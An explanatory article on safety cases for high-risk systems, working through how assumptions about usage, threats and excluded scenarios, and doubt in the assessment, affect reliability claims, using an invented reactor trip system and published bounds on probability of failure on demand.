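# Assumptions about future use, threats and negligible-probability scenarios in safety cases

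## What a safety case is and where assumptions enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator often reviews it before the system goes into service. Nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and medical devices have safety cases, and developers of the most capable AI models have recently begun to use them too.

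Nobody can observe in advance how a system will operate, so whoever writes a safety case has to make assumptions about how people will use the system, whether anyone will try to make it fail, and which events are too improbable to analyse. If one of those assumptions is false, the conclusion may be wrong even if the engineers' tests were honest and their calculations correct.

### Why regulators ask for one

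The older way to regulate a dangerous industry was to add a fixed rule after each disaster. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam (Cullen, 1996, *The Development of Safety Legislation*). Such a rule guards against a repeat of a past accident, but it is much less useful where every plant is different and the operator knows the design far better than any inspector does.

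Britain first formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links the growth of the idea to three accidents: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Piper Alpha made 106 recommendations. The government accepted a scheme in which the operator would keep the primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would review continuously (Hansard, 1990). Until then, inspectors had enforced one rigid set of regulations on all installations, according to *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991).

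The change also put the operator in charge of the assumptions, and an operator who wants to run the plant has a motive to choose ones that make it look safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case had "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Hawkins connects that failure with confirmation bias, in which people who already believe a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Regulators still worry that safety cases become paperwork exercises. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes how the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, replaced two guides with one shorter guide, partly to help operators make their safety cases practical, operational documents again.

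### Claim, argument and evidence

ONR's *Safety cases*, the new guide for inspectors, divides the reasoning in a safety case into three parts. A claim is an assertion that the operator must show to be true with appropriate confidence. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains how the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw these parts as a diagram in one of several standard notations, though ONR does not insist on any of them.

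In an invented example, a reactor has a computer-based trip system that reads sensors for temperature, pressure and coolant flow. When a reading passes a set limit, the system should drop the control rods and shut the reactor down. A demand is any occasion when the reactor needs shutting down. The operator claims that the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when next called on to act, is at most 0.001.

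That number is realistic. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) gives the same target for the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that also has a hard-wired backup with a target of one failure in ten thousand. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) puts the limit of what anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system at about one in ten thousand.

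The operator's evidence for the invented system is 4,600 simulated demands handled without a failure, an analysis of the program code, and records of how the engineers developed the system. The operator argues that the simulated demands resemble the ones the reactor will produce, and that a system with a pfd above 0.001 would very probably have failed at least once during the test.

Now suppose the operator moves the same system, unchanged, to a second reactor where pressure rises much faster after a pump stops. The pfd may well be different there, because it is an average over the demands the system meets and so depends on both the system and its surroundings. The claim that the trip system has a pfd of 0.001 is therefore incomplete unless someone specifies the reactor and how it is run.

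### Where the assumptions enter

An environment assumption is a statement about the world outside the system that the argument relies on and does not itself establish. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, shows how much rests on such statements by splitting the case for any system into four claims:

1. The requirements capture what the customer wants.
2. The assumptions correctly describe the world.
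3. The specification meets the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The finished system meets the specification, given the assumptions.

The third and fourth claims are conditional on the second. Engineers can prove them rigorously, sometimes mathematically, and still have a dangerous system because the second is false. Professional effort does not always reflect this dependence. The main guidelines for software in civil aircraft list 71 objectives for which developers may have to supply evidence, and Rushby notes that all of them concern the third and fourth claims.

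In the trip-system case, assumptions about the future enter at four places, the first of which is the scope of the claim. The operator's full claim might cover this reactor, with its present type of fuel, at up to its licensed power, with sensors recalibrated on schedule, for the next ten years. ONR expects the scope to state any limits on the validity of the case, including time periods and assumptions, and expects a full review of the plant and its safety case at least every ten years. The scope also determines which failures count. At Sizewell B, the one-in-a-thousand target covered failures to shut the reactor down and keep it safe afterwards, while needless shutdowns came under a separate requirement. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump that its makers claim is "adequately safe for routine use", where the user's guide defines routine use. The claim does not cover a patient who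 uses the pump in some other way. A narrow scope makes a claim easier to defend, but it relies on the assumption that someone will keep the system within that scope.

The safety case next lists the hazards, or potential sources of harm. For the trip system, these are the faults that call for a shutdown: a coolant pump stops, a control rod withdraws by mistake, a steam pipe breaks. The operator argues that the system deals with each fault on the list. To conclude that the reactor is protected, the operator must also assume that the list is complete. The hazard log for Hawkins's insulin pump has three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. If there is a fourth hazard, the patient can still come to harm even if the argument about the other three is flawless. Nobody can prove a list complete by inspecting the items on it, so analysts can offer only indirect evidence,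 by showing that they searched systematically.

The 4,600 simulated demands count as evidence about service only if they resemble the real ones. ONR asks that tests sample the conditions the plant can produce, that each kind of demand appear in proportion to how often it will occur, and that no test affect the result of another. The tested system should also have the same configuration as the one in the plant. If the simulator mostly generated stopped pumps, but the ageing reactor mostly produces leaking valves, then most of the tests covered demands that are no longer typical. Littlewood and colleagues call it "by no means easy" to get the frequencies right and to judge every test result correctly.

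The fourth place is the set of scenarios that the analysts considered and then left out. These differ from gaps in the hazard list because someone thought of them and decided they did not matter. The operator of the invented reactor might leave out the simultaneous failure of every temperature sensor, or an earthquake stronger than any on record in the region. Analysts have to exclude some scenarios because the list of conceivable events is endless. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, sets a demanding test for accidents that could release large amounts of radioactive material. The operator should show that the accident sequence is physically impossible or that the design makes it "extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence".

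Software engineers routinely make smaller exclusions. They judge that certain combinations of inputs cannot occur, so they do not write the program to handle them. Littlewood and colleagues report that many so-called software failures arose this way, when a program entered a state nobody had designed it for. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, whose builders reused software from Ariane 4. Conditions during launch differed from those the designers had written the software for, and it failed.

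### Usage, threats and excluded scenarios

It helps to sort environment assumptions by what could make them false, because the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Some assumptions concern usage, meaning the kinds of demand that the system will meet and how often each will occur. The operator of the trip system can study years of plant records, and partly controls the demands by deciding how to run the reactor. Littlewood and colleagues describe the possible demands on a reactor safety system, and their frequencies, as well understood, which makes reactors a favourable case. A usage assumption typically fails because conditions drift, as when the plant ages or the owner changes the fuel, or because someone reuses the system in a place its designers never had in mind.

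Other assumptions concern threats, meaning people who may try to make the system cause harm, and their abilities, resources and aims. Past frequencies are a poor guide to what attackers will do. Suppose the trip system fails only on one rare pattern of sensor readings. That pattern may never occur in ordinary service, but an attacker who knows of it can try to produce it on purpose. Attackers also learn, and ONR tells operators to review security risks regularly as threats change. It admits that the speed of that change is hard to reconcile with the slow, careful process for modifying safety software. Engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, as Feakins and colleagues point out, so a safety case may contain only a sentence or two about attackers, or none.

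The remaining kind is the assumption that an excluded scenario has a negligible probability. Data to support these assumptions are scarce, because hardly anyone has observed an event rare enough to leave out. The operator has to rely on models, physical reasoning or expert opinion instead.

An assumption can be of more than one kind. "Nobody will tamper with the sensor settings" is an assumption about threats, but if the operator defends it by calling tampering too improbable to analyse, it is also an excluded scenario. It then needs the support required for each kind.

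### Chance in the world and doubt about the assessment

Littlewood and colleagues describe software failure with probabilities because nobody knows which inputs the future will bring, or which of the untried ones will expose a fault. This uncertainty exists even though a program that fails once on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone repairs it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, call it "uncertainty-in-the-world", and a pfd measures it. If the trip system's pfd is 0.001, it will fail about once in every thousand demands over a very long run of demands like those in service.

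Uncertainty in the assessment is separate from the chance of failure. The operator claims that the pfd is at most 0.001 but may be mistaken, because the tests were finite and an assumption or a step in the reasoning may be wrong. Confidence is the degree of belief that a claim is true, expressed as a probability where possible. In ONR's phrase about accident sequences, "extremely unlikely" refers to chance and "a high degree of confidence" refers to the assessment.

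If a hundred reactors of the same design use the same trip system and its pfd really is 0.001, failures will be rare and scattered, and an engineer can predict roughly how many to expect. But if the claim is wrong because the simulator never generated one common kind of demand, it is wrong at all hundred reactors, and adding more reactors does not average out the error. Repairing a fault lowers the pfd, while further tests that find no fault leave the system unchanged and raise only the assessor's confidence. British law already requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues argue for a companion rule that operators should be as confident as reasonably practicable in their claims, but regulators had not adopted it by 2007.

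A full statement of the trip-system claim therefore has two numbers: "pfd below one in a thousand, with 99% confidence". The pfd bound describes the system in its environment, while the 99% describes the assessor's belief. On the evidence, the assessor puts the odds at 99 to 1 that the true pfd is below 0.001. This does not mean that the system works 99% of the time.

The figure of 4,600 tests comes from the probability of a clean run. If the pfd were exactly 0.001, the system would pass any one test with probability 0.999 and *n* independent tests in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 1% when *n* reaches about 4,600. A system with a higher pfd would be even less likely to pass them all. This calculation shows how unlikely a clean run would be if the claim were false. To turn that into a degree of belief in the claim, an assessor needs some opinion about the pfd before the tests.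 An assessor who began by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely would need practically the same number of tests to be 99% sure of the claim.

Lower confidence takes fewer tests. By the same formula, about 3,000 clean tests give 95% confidence and about 700 give 50%. ONR accepts 50%, which it calls a best estimate, when analysts estimate the risk of a whole plant, but it wants 95 to 99% when an operator has to justify the safety system itself. So a "pfd of 0.001" given without a confidence level could rest on 700 tests or on 4,600. Higher reliability takes much longer to demonstrate. At Sizewell B each test took about five minutes, so 4,600 tests take about sixteen days of continuous running. A claim of one in ten thousand at the same confidence needs 46,000 tests, or more than five months.

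The 99% confidence leaves 1% doubt, which is ten times as large as the claimed pfd of 0.001, and if the claim is wrong, the true pfd could be far higher. The 99% also accounts only for the limited number of tests. The formula assumes that the simulator produces demands in the same proportions as the reactor will, that the tests are independent, and that the engineers judged every result correctly, so any doubt about these assumptions adds to the 1%.

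## How doubt about an assumption lowers confidence in the conclusion

The claim that the trip system's pfd is at most 0.001 is conditional, because the tests support it only if their assumptions are true. The person who decides whether the reactor may run needs the unconditional probability that the system will fail on the next demand, which allows for the chance that the assumptions are false.

### From a conditional claim to an unconditional one

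The law of total probability connects the two figures. Write A for "the assumptions are true". A is either true or false, so the overall chance of failure is the average of the chances in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(failure) = P(failure if A is true) × P(A is true) + P(failure if A is false) × P(A is false)

Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the simulator generated each kind of demand in the right proportion. The pfd is 0.001 if it did, but the assessor guesses 0.02 if it did not, because the tests would then have had little chance of finding some of the faults that matter. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195, nearly double the 0.001 that would apply if the assessor had no doubt about the simulator.

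The tests supply the pfd only for the case where the assumption is true. The assessor has to judge how likely the assumption is to be true, and how badly the system might perform if it is false. That last figure is usually the hardest to defend, because the operator collected the evidence supposing the assumption was true. Leaving the doubt out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero, or to treating a false assumption as harmless.

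Doubt matters more as the claimed risk gets smaller. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider an assessor who is 99% confident that a system's probability of catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹), and certain that it is at most one in a thousand even if that claim is wrong. The overall upper bound on the probability of failure is then about one in a hundred thousand (10⁻⁵), ten thousand times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Strengthening the claim to one in a trillion at the same confidence would leave the bound at about 10⁻⁵.

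Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates the point with an airline passenger. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger who boards a new model knowing nothing more about it faces a risk of up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand. The percentages are invented, but the calculation would be the same for real ones.

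Each airliner model in this example is either far safer than one crash in a thousand flights or ten times worse, so the average of one in a thousand is right for a single flight but misleading for a long series. If every flight carried an independent risk of one in a thousand, a model would have a 37% chance of completing a thousand flights without an accident. In Strigini's example the chance is about 90%, because the good models will almost certainly complete all thousand flights and the bad ones almost certainly will not. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) warn in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* against using such an average to make predictions over many demands.

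### The worst case behind a single statement of confidence

An assessor may be willing to say only "I am 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.001". This doesn't specify how far below 0.001 the pfd might be, or how high it might be if the assessor is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the highest chance of failure compatible with such a statement.

Call the doubt *x* and the claimed limit *y*. The assessor has spread a belief of 1 − *x* somewhere between 0 and *y*, and a belief of *x* somewhere between *y* and 1. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of the possible pfds, weighted by belief. It is highest when each share of belief sits at the top of its range, with 1 − *x* at *y* and *x* at 1, where the system fails every time. The average is then

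(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

For the trip system, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.001, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.011, which is eleven times the limit in the claim.

Assessors sometimes try to allow for remaining doubt by building in a margin. If they need a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001, for example, they gather evidence for 0.0001, and once they are confident of the stronger claim they treat the weaker one as certain. Bishop and colleagues describe this kind of reasoning during the licensing of Sizewell B. The computer-based protection system was originally meant to achieve a pfd of 0.0001, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 0.001 would be sufficient, partly because a stronger claim could be made for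 the simpler backup system. It was never clear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or what they should do about the remaining doubt.

The formula shows how much confidence such a margin requires. If *y* is 0.0001 and the result must not exceed 0.001, *x* can be at most about 0.0009, so the assessor must be 99.91% confident of the stronger claim. That takes about 70,000 tests without a failure, by the formula for clean runs in the previous section, or eight months of continuous running at Sizewell B's five minutes per test. The same 0.09% must also cover every other doubt, such as doubt about the simulator, which further runs on that simulator do not reduce.

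| Confidence | Claimed limit on the pfd | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.0110 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 99% | 0.000001 | 0.0100 |
| 99.91% | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| 99.9% | 0 (a perfect system) | 0.0010 |

The result can never be smaller than the doubt, so an assessor would need more than 99.999% confidence to support a figure of one in a hundred thousand this way. Bloomfield and colleagues thought real experts were unlikely ever to express that much confidence, and expected that nobody would believe them if they did.

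The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that a system whose claim is wrong will fail on every demand. A trip system that has just passed 4,600 tests clearly does not, even if the tests were unrepresentative. Bishop and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the 2007 paper, call the bound too conservative to be useful on its own, though it improves quickly once an assessor takes account of safe operation. The worst case also falls if the assessor can defend a limit on how wrong the claim might be. If the trip system's pfd is certainly no more than a hundred times the claimed value, the worst case falls from 0.011 to about 0.002. But that limit is a further claim about what happens when the assumptions are false, and it needs its own evidence.

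### What twelve experts believed

People's actual opinions are less extreme than the worst case, but doubt still raises the average pfd. A pfd cannot be less than zero but can easily be many times the best guess, so a less certain assessor has to allow mainly for higher values. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a standard skewed curve whose most likely pfd stays at 0.003. The average pfd is 0.004 when the curve is narrow, and rises to 0.01 when the curve is wide enough that the assessor is only 67% sure the pfd is below 0.01.

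They also ran an experiment with 12 experts from several European countries, all familiar with safety systems. The experts heard a 20-minute presentation about a safety function from a nuclear research project and judged its pfd. They judged it again after each had asked for more information, after everyone had seen all the answers, and after a group discussion. Three experts doubted the system so strongly that they gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that it belonged in "safety integrity level 2" or better, which means a pfd below 0.01. Yet the average pfd implied by their opinions was 0.01, right at the limit.

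This was a small experiment on one system, with no true pfd to compare with the answers, so we cannot tell whether the experts were right. But it does show that people can be 90% confident of a limit while their own beliefs put the average risk at that limit. For 90% confidence in a pfd below 0.01, the worst-case bound is 0.109, about eleven times what these experts' fuller opinions implied.

Safety assessors often credit a system with one level less than the evidence seems to indicate, and Bloomfield and colleagues think their results support this practice. They suggest subtracting two levels when a case relies mainly on expert judgement and compliance with a development process.

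### Adding up the doubts in an argument

A safety case usually depends on many assumptions at once. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, derive a limit on the total doubt from the doubt about each premise. Suppose the conclusion follows when premises A and B are both true. Then it can be false only if at least one of them is false, and

P(A or B is false) = P(A is false) + P(B is false) − P(both are false)

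The chance that both premises are false cannot be negative, so the doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. This bound holds for any number of premises, whether or not they are independent.

In the trip-system case, the limited number of tests leaves 1% doubt. Suppose the assessor also has 2% doubt that the simulated demands were representative, 1% that the tests were independent, 1% that the engineers judged every result correctly and 0.5% that the tested version matches the installed one. No single doubt exceeds 2%, but the total could be as high as 5.5%. With *x* at 0.055, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.056, or one in eighteen.

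If the premises are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidences instead of adding the doubts, which gives 94.6% here rather than 94.5%. The two methods nearly agree when the doubts are few and small. With six premises at 90% each, multiplying gives 53% confidence and adding gives 40%.

Both methods give very low confidence for a large case. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument in which every step needs four premises and the assessor is 99% sure of each item at the bottom. Multiplying the confidences gives 96% after one step, 85% after two, 52% after three and 7% after four. Adding the doubts leaves no confidence by the fourth step. Yet modern aircraft have very large bodies of safety evidence and excellent safety records.

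Part of the explanation is that the sum of the doubts about the premises is only an upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion. A conclusion can be true even when one of its premises is false, and doubts can overlap. In one of their examples, an aircraft computer must stop its programs from interfering with each other's timing and memory, and the same operating-system software enforces both rules. If a fault in that software is the only thing that could break either rule, adding the two doubts counts the same doubt twice.

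Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they keep multiplication for premises that form a chain, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Their example is a claim, from a study by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. Monitoring has to detect a new kind of attack (48% confidence), staff have to revise the safety case in time (81%), and they then have to take the system offline (56%). Multiplication gives the correct answer of about 22%, whereas the doubts add up to more than 100%, so adding them guarantees no minimum level of confidence.

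### Two lines of argument that share an assumption

Engineers often support a claim with two lines of argument, or legs, in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) gives 90%. If the two legs are independent, the probability that both fail is 5% × 10%, so the combined doubt is 0.5%.

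That calculation breaks down if both legs rely on the same assumption. Let *a* be the doubt about the shared assumption. When it is false, both legs fail together, so the doubt that remains after combining them is at least *a*. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the doubts about each leg's other premises, and these are independent, the total is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂

Suppose the trip-system operator has one leg based on simulated demands and another based on a mathematical analysis of the program, and both take their list of possible reactor conditions from the same engineering study. The assessor has 2% doubt about the study, 5% about the rest of the testing leg and 10% about the rest of the analysis. The combined doubt is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.10, or about 2.5%. An assessor who overlooked the shared study would calculate 6.9% doubt for the testing leg and 11.8% for the analysis, multiply them,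 and report 0.8%. Adding a third leg that used the same study, with 10% doubt of its own, would lower the combined doubt only to 2.05%. However many such legs the operator adds, getting below 2% requires checking the study or finding a leg that does not use it.

"Doubt" here means the chance that neither leg supports the claim. If neither does, the trip system might still be reliable, but the safety case would give no reason to think so.

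Bloomfield and Rushby allow for dependence between the legs by multiplying the combined confidence by their confidence that the legs are adequately diverse and independent. If they are 90% sure of that, the 99.5% becomes 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% they had from testing alone. The reduction makes sense if the 10% doubt is about something both legs depend on. If the doubt is only about whether the legs overlap, the reduction is too large, because an overlapping second leg is redundant and the testing leg would still give 95%.

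Shared assumptions are easy to miss. Testers judge whether each result is correct using a test oracle, which they often derive from the same specification the programmers used. If the specification is wrong, the program and the oracle may be wrong in the same way, and the program will pass. Bloomfield and Rushby model this with made-up probabilities. In their model, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the testers first require high confidence that the specification is testable.

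### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Nearly all of these percentages are opinions, and some researchers doubt that calculations built on them can be trusted. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published techniques. They changed some of the inputs in the inventors' own examples and checked whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. The other three had no worked example that they could reproduce or sensibly vary.

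In one example, the claim "system S is safe" depended on two hazards being eliminated and the hazard list being complete. With 85% confidence in the list, the technique gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. The technique would therefore leave someone fairly sure that the system was safe even if they thought the list was almost certainly incomplete.

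Another technique rated an argument covering 21 hazards. The evidence about one hazard was very bad, but the support for the overall safety claim still came to 0.765 on a scale from 0 to 1. Merging 19 of the well-handled hazards into one lowered the rating to 0.079, even though neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

They also looked for evidence that the techniques work in practice. They found one experiment with 31 Master's students and one opinion survey of 21 safety experts, and neither could establish that the results were accurate. They proposed testing instead whether different assessors get similar answers when they apply a technique to the same argument, whether acceptable arguments about the same system score alike, and whether systems that score higher have fewer accidents. Until such evidence exists, they see no justification for using the techniques to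 decide which critical systems to deploy.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these techniques use one number both to judge whether an argument is sound and to measure confidence in it. In their own method, reviewers first decide whether they accept each premise and whether the conclusion follows, and they calculate confidence only if the argument passes. An argument that relied on a hazard list in which reviewers had 0.1% confidence would fail this first step. If an argument passes, reviewers multiply their confidence in the handling of the listed hazards by their confidence in the list. If the first is 90%, then 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% overall, and 99.9% gives 89.9%.

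Fréchet bounds give the limits on a combined probability when only the separate probabilities are known, and they help in choosing a formula that fits how the premises relate to each other. If two claims have probabilities of 95% and 90%, the chance that both are true is between 85% and 90%, and the chance that at least one is true is between 95% and 100%. Adding the doubts of 5% and 10% gives a total doubt of 15%, which corresponds to the lower limit of 85% for both being true. If the claims are instead two legs of an argument that may overlap completely, the safe figure is the confidence in the better leg, 95%.

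This answers the objection about the hazard list, since the result now changes sensibly with doubt about completeness. It only partly answers the objection about how analysts divide up hazards. For premises that cover separate parts of the risk, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average. With equal weights, two parts at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if an analyst splits the stronger part into ten pieces at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller piece would be lower. A better answer is to divide the original part's weight among the ten pieces, which keeps the average at 72.5%. Someone then has to justify the weights, and Graydon and Holloway found that published examples with weighted hazards had used equal ones.

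Bloomfield and Rushby have not met the demand for evidence. They offer worked examples and mathematical reasons, but no trial in which separate assessors reached similar figures and no comparison with later failures. Their method also requires assessors to judge how the premises are related, which they could get wrong. For three premises at 90%, 85% and 80%, the formulas give anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on that judgment. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the numbers as a supplement to logical review, for comparing arguments and finding weak points, which is a much more modest use than certifying a reactor.

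Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, prefer not to use probabilities because, they argue, a probability does not show how much knowledge supports it. In their scheme, a reviewer marks a claim true or false only when the knowledge is strong, or when someone can enforce the claim or detect that it has become invalid. Otherwise, the reviewer marks it uncertain. If the justification for a step is uncertain, so is the conclusion, and they would not accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty. The scheme avoids false precision, but it treats a 1% doubt and a 40% doubt alike, and "uncertain" cannot be used in the law of total probability. They had not yet tried the scheme on a real case.

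The basic inequalities are better supported than the techniques. Graydon and Holloway say they do not claim to have found errors in the underlying probability theory. The bound *x* + *y* − *xy* and the sum of doubts show what an assessor's opinions imply, but they cannot make those opinions accurate. For example, an assessor might be 95% sure that the trip system's pfd is below one in ten thousand, and want to promise a chance of failure no higher than one in a thousand. The 5% doubt rules that out unless the assessor can also show that, if the claim is wrong, the system would still fail on no more than about 1.8% of demands.

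## The usage profile: what happens when a system is used differently from how it was tested

The assessor of the trip system allowed a 5% chance that the simulator had produced demands in the wrong proportions, and guessed that the pfd would then be 0.02. This scenario contributed about half of the overall risk. An assessor can often calculate this pfd instead of guessing it, because the test results limit how far it can plausibly rise when the proportions change.

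The kinds of demand and their proportions make up the system's usage profile, which reliability engineers usually call the operational profile.

### One system, two failure probabilities

Sort the demands into classes so that each demand belongs to exactly one. If class *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of all demands, and the system fails on a fraction *q*ᵢ of the demands in that class, then

pfd = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*q*ₘ

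The pfd is therefore the average of the class pfds, weighted by how often each class occurs. In this invented example, the trip system handles stopped pumps very well and leaking valves less well.

| Kind of demand | pfd for that kind | Share of demands, new reactor | Share of demands, aged reactor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped pump | 0.0002 | 80% | 30% |
| Control rod withdrawn by mistake | 0.001 | 15% | 10% |
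| Leaking valve | 0.004 | 5% | 60% |
| All demands | | pfd 0.0005 | pfd 0.0026 |

The operator's claim of 0.001 is true for the new reactor and false for the aged one, although nobody has touched the trip system.

A weighted average can't exceed the highest number that goes into it. So if the operator could show that the trip system fails on at most one in a thousand demands of each kind, that limit would hold under any usage profile, but showing this takes many more tests.

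As with other doubts, an error in the usage profile matters more when the claimed risk is smaller. If the testers overlook a kind of demand that makes up one in ten thousand of all demands, and the system fails on every one of them, this adds 0.0001 to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). That is a tenth of a claimed pfd of 0.001, but a hundred times a claimed pfd of 0.000001.

### Where profiles come from

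The most direct source of test inputs is a record of real operation. When new software replaces an older control system, engineers can feed it the sensor readings that the plant actually produced and compare its responses with those of the old system. These inputs are realistic, but for safety systems there are rarely enough of them. Littlewood and Strigini's *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, gives the example of a plant where the conditions for a shutdown have arisen ten times since it opened, which provides only ten of the thousands of test cases the operator needs.

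Engineers can also borrow a profile from a comparable system. But plants of the same type differ in the age and make of their equipment, the time they spend in each mode of operation, and the procedures their staff follow. Similarly, cars of the same model fail at different rates because their drivers accelerate and change gear differently. Pooling data from many sites gives an average profile, which is good enough for predicting the total number of failures across them. It may not describe any single site, though, so a regulator licensing one dangerous plant needs the profile of that plant.

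If no records exist, engineers can build a simulator. For a missile, they would combine the laws of ballistics with measured statistics on wind and turbulence. A simulator can generate as many demands as the testers want, even for a plant that nobody has built yet. Its main weakness is that the same misunderstanding of the plant can enter both the simulator and the software requirements. Littlewood and Strigini point out that tests on such a simulator may be unable to reveal the resulting fault.

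Experts fill the remaining gaps with their own judgement. Engineers who know a plant well can often say roughly how frequently each kind of fault will occur. Experts are less reliable about software that people operate directly, because users use new functions in ways nobody foresaw.

With any of these sources, testers need to know which conditions occur together as well as how often each one occurs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, 45% of a hospital's patients are male and 10% of all patients are pregnant. A program that generated test cases from those two figures independently would make 4.5% of the patients pregnant men. Similarly, one fault in a reactor can change several sensor readings at once, so a test that varied each reading separately would mostly produce combinations that never happen.

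Littlewood and Strigini know of no definitive way to measure how accurate a testing profile was, even once the true profile is known from real use. They still recommend comparing the two, because a large difference is a sign to the operator that the reliability figure may be wrong.

### How far the bound can rise

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) shows how to use failure-free tests to calculate a conservative bound on a system's probability of failure per demand when its real usage profile differs from the test profile.

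Suppose the testers ran *n*₁ tests in class 1, *n*₂ in class 2 and so on, and saw no failures. For any set of class pfds, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *q*₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − *q*₂)^*n*₂ × … × (1 − *q*ₘ)^*n*ₘ

For 95% confidence, Bishop and Povyakalo keep only the combinations of class pfds that would have produced a failure-free run at least 5% of the time. They then weight each remaining combination by the new profile and take the highest weighted average as the upper bound on the system's pfd.

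A computer can find the bound by trial, but a formula shows what it depends on. To get one, they replace each (1 − *q*)^*n* with e^(−*qn*), which is never smaller, so any error is on the safe side. The combinations that remain are then those for which

*q*₁*n*₁ + *q*₂*n*₂ + … + *q*ₘ*n*ₘ ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0

The 3.0 works like a budget for making the system as bad as the evidence allows. Raising the pfd of a class uses up the budget in proportion to the number of tests in that class, and it raises the overall pfd in proportion to how common the class is in service. The worst case therefore spends everything on the class with the highest ratio of service frequency to tests:

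bound = 3.0 × the largest value of *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ

For 99% confidence the 3.0 becomes 4.6.

If the tests match service exactly, *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is 1/*N* for every class, where *N* is the total number of tests. The bound is then 3.0/*N*, so 3,000 clean tests support a pfd of 0.001, as in the earlier calculation for clean runs. If the profiles differ, the bound is 3.0/*N* times the largest value of *p*ᵢ/*p̂*ᵢ, where *p̂*ᵢ is the share of the tests that fell in class *i*. Bishop and Povyakalo call this largest value the scale factor, and it is the same at every level of confidence.

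In one example, testers ran 3,000 tests across five classes, but only six were in class 3. In service, class 3 is ten percentage points more common than expected, and class 5 is ten points less common.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share in service | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 1 |
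| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.8 |

The formula raises the bound 51-fold, from 0.001 to 0.051. The exact calculation gives 0.040, a 40-fold rise. The two differ because the formula is an approximation that is poor when a class has very few tests.

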